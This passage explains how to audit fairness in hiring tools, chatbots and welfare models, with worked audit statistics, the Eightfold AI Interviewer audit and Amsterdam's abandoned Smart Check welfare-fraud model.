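A correspondence test counts any difference between groups as a fault. This makes sense for identical résumés, but some questions have different correct answers for different groups. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, call the ability to recognise this "difference awareness". They separate questions of fact from questions of value:

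- **Descriptive:** does the compulsory military draft in the United States apply to women as it does to men? It applies only to men, so a model that treats the sexes alike gives the wrong answer.
- **Normative:** is it more harmful to call a Muslim person a terrorist than to call a girl one? Someone who answers yes may point to a stereotype that affects Muslims, but the answer depends on a judgement about harm.

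An auditor can check the answer to the descriptive question against the law, but for the normative question has to say whose values determine the correct answer and why. Wang and colleagues also distinguish both kinds of question from tests of association, which measure whether a model links a group with some trait.

Tests of ten models on 16,000 questions from eight scenarios showed that difference awareness is a separate dimension of fairness and that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire. A public example came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced racially diverse images of soldiers and political figures from historical settings where almost all of them had been white men. Anthis and colleagues cite the case to show how little outsiders could learn about why it happened.

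*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers another explanation for such failures. A model may have learned the relevant difference but still apply the simpler rule that everyone should get the same treatment. The paper tests a prompt that tells the model to identify any relevant differences before deciding. On four benchmarks and ten models, this worked significantly better than asking for the decision in one step. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since breaking a hard question into steps can help for other reasons. It suggests that an auditor should try more than one prompt before concluding that a model hasn't learned the difference.

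### Differences in ordinary conversations

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) distinguishes fairness to the people a model evaluates, which it calls third-person fairness, from fairness to the user, which it calls first-person fairness. It notes that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's. Some chatbots store the user's first name, so two people who ask for the same help could get different answers because of their names. The paper concentrates on the most harmful differences, which are worse answers, such as less accurate ones, and answers that reinforce stereotypes.

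Open-ended replies are hard to compare, so some researchers limit the form of the answer. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller models with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They asked for a yes, a no or a single number, and chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on race or sex. A typical request described two days of unexplained weight loss and asked whether to see a doctor.

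The researchers signalled the user's race in four ways: a stored first name, earlier conversations, an explicit label such as "Black male", and a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English. They measured how much each signal changed the answers compared with no signal. The pattern of changes depended more on the type of signal than on the user's race. With the same type of signal, the correlation between the changes for Black and white users was about 0.98 (1 would be an identical pattern). With different types of signal, the correlation for users of the same race was only about 0.66.

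The apparent bias also depended on how the user's race was signalled. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no average gap between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones. An auditor who tested only names could report that a chatbot treats Black and white users alike and miss worse advice for people who write in a dialect. Dialect also changes the wording of the question, so a gap may come partly from how well the model handles that wording. That would still be a problem for the user but would need a different fix.

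Yes-or-no answers leave out tone, detail and encouragement. Two users who ask whether to see a doctor could both get a "yes", while one gets a careful explanation and the other a single line.

### Political even-handedness

In public debate, a "biased" chatbot often means one that favours a political side. Political bias is separate from how a model treats people of different races or sexes. A model could argue equally well for and against a tax cut and still suggest lower salaries for women, or it could treat every job applicant alike and refuse to write speeches for one party.

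The US government has adopted this political sense in its rules for buying language models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo to federal agencies, followed in December. It applies two principles from the order:

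- **Truth-seeking.** Models must "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty, according to Government Executive (2025).
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not slant their answers towards what the memo calls "ideological dogmas".

The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reports that the memo directs companies that want federal contracts to measure and disclose their models' political bias. The memo also calls for agencies to review existing contracts. Later guidance from the Department of Energy (2026) on its own purchasing covers the memo and states that agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models.

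An auditor could test even-handedness with matched requests, much as in a correspondence test. One request might ask for the best case for stricter immigration rules and the other for the best case against them. The auditor would compare how often the model refuses, how strong its arguments are and how many warnings it adds. But somebody has to choose the topics and decide which positions count as opposites, and those choices are open to political dispute.

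The two principles can also conflict. If one side of a debate relies on a false statistic, a model that presents both sides as equally well supported is neutral in one sense but inaccurate. If the model corrects the statistic instead, that side's supporters may call it biased. Auditors therefore need to state in their report whether "neutral" means equal treatment of both positions or the same standard of evidence for each.

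The rules may also affect work on fairness between groups. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the order includes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" among the ideological biases it is meant to exclude. Gerszberg and colleagues had tried to reduce gender gaps by adding a sentence about those values to the prompt, but it didn't work consistently. A company selling hiring software to a federal agency now has a second reason to avoid that wording, though it still must not discriminate against applicants.

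## Reporting the result and testing the repair

Whether an auditor has tested a simple scoring formula or a language model, other people can check the finding only if the report lets them repeat the test or dispute its assumptions. A useful report covers:

- **The decision:** the system, its version and cut-off, the job, the dates, and where the system's part in the decision ends.
- **The definition:** which one the auditor chose and why, which others the system failed, and which the auditor didn't test.
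- **The groups:** the categories, how the auditor learned who belonged to each, and how many people's membership is unknown.
- **The data:** where they came from, and whether they describe real people.
- **The threshold and the uncertainty:** how large a gap the auditor allowed, when the auditor set that limit, and how far chance could have moved the result.
- **The auditor:** who ran the tests, and who chose and paid the auditor.

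To help anyone who later wants to repeat the work, Huang and Hooker also have the auditor record the time and software version of every test. The auditor stores the data with a digital fingerprint, which would reveal any later change to the data.

For the hiring screen, suppose that 400 applicants from each group took the work test. The auditor's statement could then read:

> We examined whether version 3.1 of the screen sends an applicant for an office job at this employer to a recruiter, but not what the recruiters then decide. The employer chose and paid us. Before seeing any results, we chose equal opportunity as the main definition, because wrongful rejection is the mistake that most harms suitable applicants. We allowed a ratio between the groups of 0.8 to 1.25 on every measure. From 1,000 applicants in each group, all of whom stated their group, we drew 400 per group at random for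 a work test. The markers did not know anyone's group. The screen had selected 160 of the 200 suitable people in group A and 64 of the 80 in group B, or 80% of each. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.90 to 1.11, so the screen **passes** equal opportunity. It **fails** demographic parity, with selection rates of 50% and 32%, and predictive parity, with precision of 80% and 50%. The false positive rates were both 20%, but the interval for their ratio is 0.74 to 1.35, so we have **insufficient information** to confirm equalized odds. We did not test individual or counterfactual fairness, or any other groups. This finding expires after a year, or sooner if anyone changes the software, the cut-off or the job.

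The employer could truthfully shorten this to "The screen passed an independent bias audit." A rejected applicant from group B would then never learn that the impact ratio was 0.64. A statistician who wanted a tolerance of five percentage points would not learn that the interval for the difference in true positive rates is about nine points either way, which would make the verdict under that tolerance "insufficient information". The auditor would need work tests from about 1,200 applicants per group to settle the question.

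### What the Eightfold audit established

Eightfold, one of the hiring-software vendors that applicants are suing, sells AI Interviewer. A language model writes questions for the job, and the software asks them aloud and transcribes the answers. A second model scores the transcript from 0 to 5 on several criteria, and hiring managers see only the average. The auditing firm BABL AI gave the product a "pass" for disparate impact, governance and risk assessment in its *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2026).

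Eightfold ran the bias tests itself. BABL AI read the company's documents, interviewed its employees, watched some of the analysis and inspected samples of the data. Its formal opinion is that Eightfold's testing and results meet BABL AI's criteria "in all material respects".

Those criteria mostly concern how the company tested. Eightfold had to describe its data, calculate an impact ratio for each group and analyse the uncertainty. If a ratio fell below 0.8, the company had to justify it based on the possible causes. A product with a ratio of 0.6 could therefore pass if the auditor accepted the explanation.

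In the event, every ratio was above 0.8:

| Comparison | Data | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 1,645 real candidates who stated their gender | 0.990 |
| Seven racial and ethnic groups | 1,666 simulated interviews | 0.963 |
| Sex and race combined, 14 groups | The same number of simulated interviews | 0.939 |
| Over and under 40 | 2,880 real candidates, with ages inferred | 0.902 |

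The result for gender has the best support, although 1,235 candidates did not state theirs. The age table covers everyone, so a reader can estimate how those 1,235 people scored. If Eightfold used the same median for both tables, about 69% of them scored at or above it, compared with 75% of the people who stated their gender. Even if all 1,235 were women, the ratio for women would still be above 0.9.

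A small change in how the scoring rate was calculated is more worrying. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* counts only people who score *above* the median. Eightfold counted people *at or above* it, which included about 73% of the real candidates. At most half of them can have scored above the median, so more than a fifth must have scored exactly at it. If 50% of the men and 38% of the women scored above the median, the ratio would be 0.76 under the city's wording, while the published ratio would still be 0.990. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out.

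Eightfold had too little real data to test for race, so it had a language model play job candidates with 12 personalities, such as "anxious" and "evasive", and gave them names associated with different groups. The highest- and lowest-scoring racial groups differed by only six interviews out of 238 each, which is fair evidence that names had little effect on the scores. But the name was the only signal of race, so the test would not detect a problem that affected only people with a particular accent, such as transcription software mishearing them more often. BABL AI highlights the use of simulated data and warns that real interviews may differ.

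The tables also combine different jobs, and in the pymetrics study, combining jobs hid large gaps in particular positions. Eightfold tested the default questions and scoring criteria, but customers can edit them. The city's formula leaves out error rates.

Eightfold AI's customer page, *AI Interviewer, audited for bias* (2026), announces that the product "passed", whereas BABL AI's opinion is about Eightfold's testing. The page also publishes the tables, discloses the use of simulated interviews and acknowledges that no audit can certify a model as free of bias. That is far better than reporting only a pass, but neither document gives the results of the uncertainty analysis that the criteria require.

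The pass suggests that Eightfold followed a documented procedure and found no large gap between men and women at the median, and no large gap linked to names in simulated interviews. BABL AI states that it did not certify the product as "bias-free".

### Who chooses the metric and the auditor

New York's law specified the metric for the Eightfold audit. When no law specifies one, the client often has a large say in which metric is used, as auditors reported in the Schiff interviews. Choosing metrics selectively can make a system look better than it is, even if every published number is correct.

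In *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, BABL AI's chief executive, Brown (2026), advises choosing the most defensible metric for the particular use and writing down the reasons. Brown distinguishes two kinds of audit. In an "attestation", the client tests its own system and the auditor verifies the results. In a "direct engagement", the auditor does the testing, which Brown calls more thorough. The Eightfold audit fits the description of an attestation.

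New York requires an independent auditor, but its definition of independence allows the client to choose and pay the auditor. According to the National Law Review, the rules disqualify anyone involved in using, developing or distributing the tool, and anyone who has an employment relationship with an employer that wants to use it.

A two-year experiment on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For the other factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had independent agencies recheck some readings. In the second year they added a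 bonus for accuracy. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment would achieve without rechecks. Rechecking is also easier for pollution than for fairness, because someone can measure the same chimney again and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second fairness auditor could catch a false calculation but would have no such standard for telling whether the first auditor had chosen a convenient definition.

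*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects similar evidence from other industries. Car owners who can choose their inspectors favour lenient ones, and a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. Rotating auditors has had mixed results, because a new auditor also knows less about the company. Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accrediting body appoint auditors, or that a central fund pay them. They also propose an oversight board that could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

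Auditors can adopt other safeguards without waiting for a new law. For example, they can write a dated plan containing the choices that Huang and Hooker want fixed in advance, and file it with someone outside the company. A client that already knows how its system performs could still ask for a lenient test at the start.

Publishing several metrics helps with that, and the simplest way to do it is to publish the four counts of right and wrong decisions for each group, as in the hiring screen's original tables. From those eight numbers, anyone could calculate all the group measures that compare yes-or-no decisions. Auditors may have to withhold the counts for very small groups to protect privacy.

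Outside researchers also need access to the system, but they may face legal threats instead. Raji and colleagues report that New York University researchers studying Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. Even hired auditors may see only what the client permits. HireVue, which sells interviewing software, let its auditor review the documents for one assessment but provided no independent test of its data or models. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, recommends that the law require auditors to disclose the key parts of their findings so that others can review them.

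### Whether audits give false assurance

Some critics think better reports would not solve the main problem. ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that audits give companies legitimacy without making them change anything. A company can show the report to a court, a regulator or its own staff as evidence that it took care. People harmed by the system then find it harder to get the system re-examined. If the auditor finds bias, often nobody can force the company to fix it.

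Companies have used audits in this way. Raji and colleagues describe how Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method developed by the American Civil Liberties Union. The company was facing legal action in several places over how it had collected people's photographs, a complaint that equal accuracy did not address.

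The reply is that even narrow audits have produced changes. *Gender Shades* examined only how well a few products classified faces, but Raji and colleagues credit it with exposing a gap in the US government's own testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had tested facial recognition for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When it did measure them, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Other outside investigations led to lawsuits, redesigned products and voluntary halts to sales. Internal reviews can matter too. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after its own staff found that it discriminated against women, according to *Who Audits the Auditors?*

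These examples show what audits can achieve, but they are well-known successes. Birhane and colleagues reviewed the field and concluded that such effects are fairly uncommon. Most of the successes also came from outsiders who chose their own questions and published the answers, so they are weaker evidence that audits work when a company commissions and controls them, the kind critics mainly object to. The critics' proposed remedies, such as giving affected people a right to challenge decisions, could work alongside an audit, since someone still has to find out whether the system treats groups differently.

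### Amsterdam's attempt to repair a model

A finding of bias helps people only if someone acts on it, and Amsterdam's experience shows how hard that can be. The city built a model called Smart Check to select which welfare applications its staff should investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them finding real errors. Investigators could demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes, so a wrongly flagged applicant could be harmed even if they eventually received the money.

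The main sources are *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the Pulitzer Center's account of the same investigation. The city gave the journalists the model's code but could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and returned only the counts for each group. The journalists had to trust those counts, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Still, other agencies could use the same arrangement to let outsiders test their systems without releasing personal data.

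The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It defined fairness as an equal "false positive share", meaning the model should wrongly flag the same percentage of *all* applicants in each group. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

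The original model failed this test, and other measures gave different pictures of the same decisions:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
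| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The figures also show a weakness in the city's definition. They imply that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7% of each group, it would have met the definition perfectly, but a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. All these figures depend on investigators' judgements about which applications deserved attention, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

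To repair the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that investigators had considered worth pursuing, the data scientists gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. They did the opposite for the remaining cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between traits common among non-Western applicants and a need for investigation.

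The repair worked on the measure it targeted. The original model had wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and the new model flagged both about equally. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, and also between full-time parents and people without children, a gap the city had not examined.

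In 2023 the city tried the adjusted model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with real problems.

The model's cut-off was probably too low for ordinary applicants, because more than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags but finds the reversal harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, and neither account gives a confidence interval. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 72 of 800 men and 88 of 800 women, the difference would also be 22%, and chance alone would produce one at least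 that large nearly a fifth of the time.

The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. The team wanted about another year to improve it, but in November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

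A council of benefit recipients and advocates had asked the city to abandon the plan in March 2022, before the pilot. They argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Adjusting the error rates could not have answered that objection. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, Hilde Weerts, who studies algorithmic fairness, makes a related argument for addressing the causes of discrimination instead of adding "some optimization on top" afterwards.

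### How to test a repair

Huang and Hooker recommend that when a system fails a test, the auditor first look for the factor behind the gap, then repeat the test within smaller segments to locate the problem. The company can remove or recalibrate that factor, or retrain the model with a fairness constraint. The auditor then has to test the new version as carefully as the old one.

This test needs new applicants. Suppose a vendor tries 20 repaired versions of the hiring screen, each of which really selects 80% of suitable people in group A and 70% in group B. The vendor tests them all on the same 200 suitable people from group A and 80 from group B, then keeps the version with the smallest gap. If chance affected each version separately, that version would probably show almost no gap in the test, and the ten-percentage-point gap would reappear when the employer began using it. Because the versions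 are tested on the same people, chance affects them in much the same way. This makes the effect smaller, but the chosen version would still look fairer than it is.

The auditor should also recalculate every measure in the original report, for every group and combination of groups, because a repair can move the harm to people whose results nobody was checking. Before using the new version for live decisions, the company can run it on incoming applications without acting on its output. The company should also agree in advance how large a gap would make it stop, since a team that has spent years on a project will find that hard to decide later.

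Finally, the auditor should test whatever would replace the system. Amsterdam had tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often than others. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to relying on them. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.
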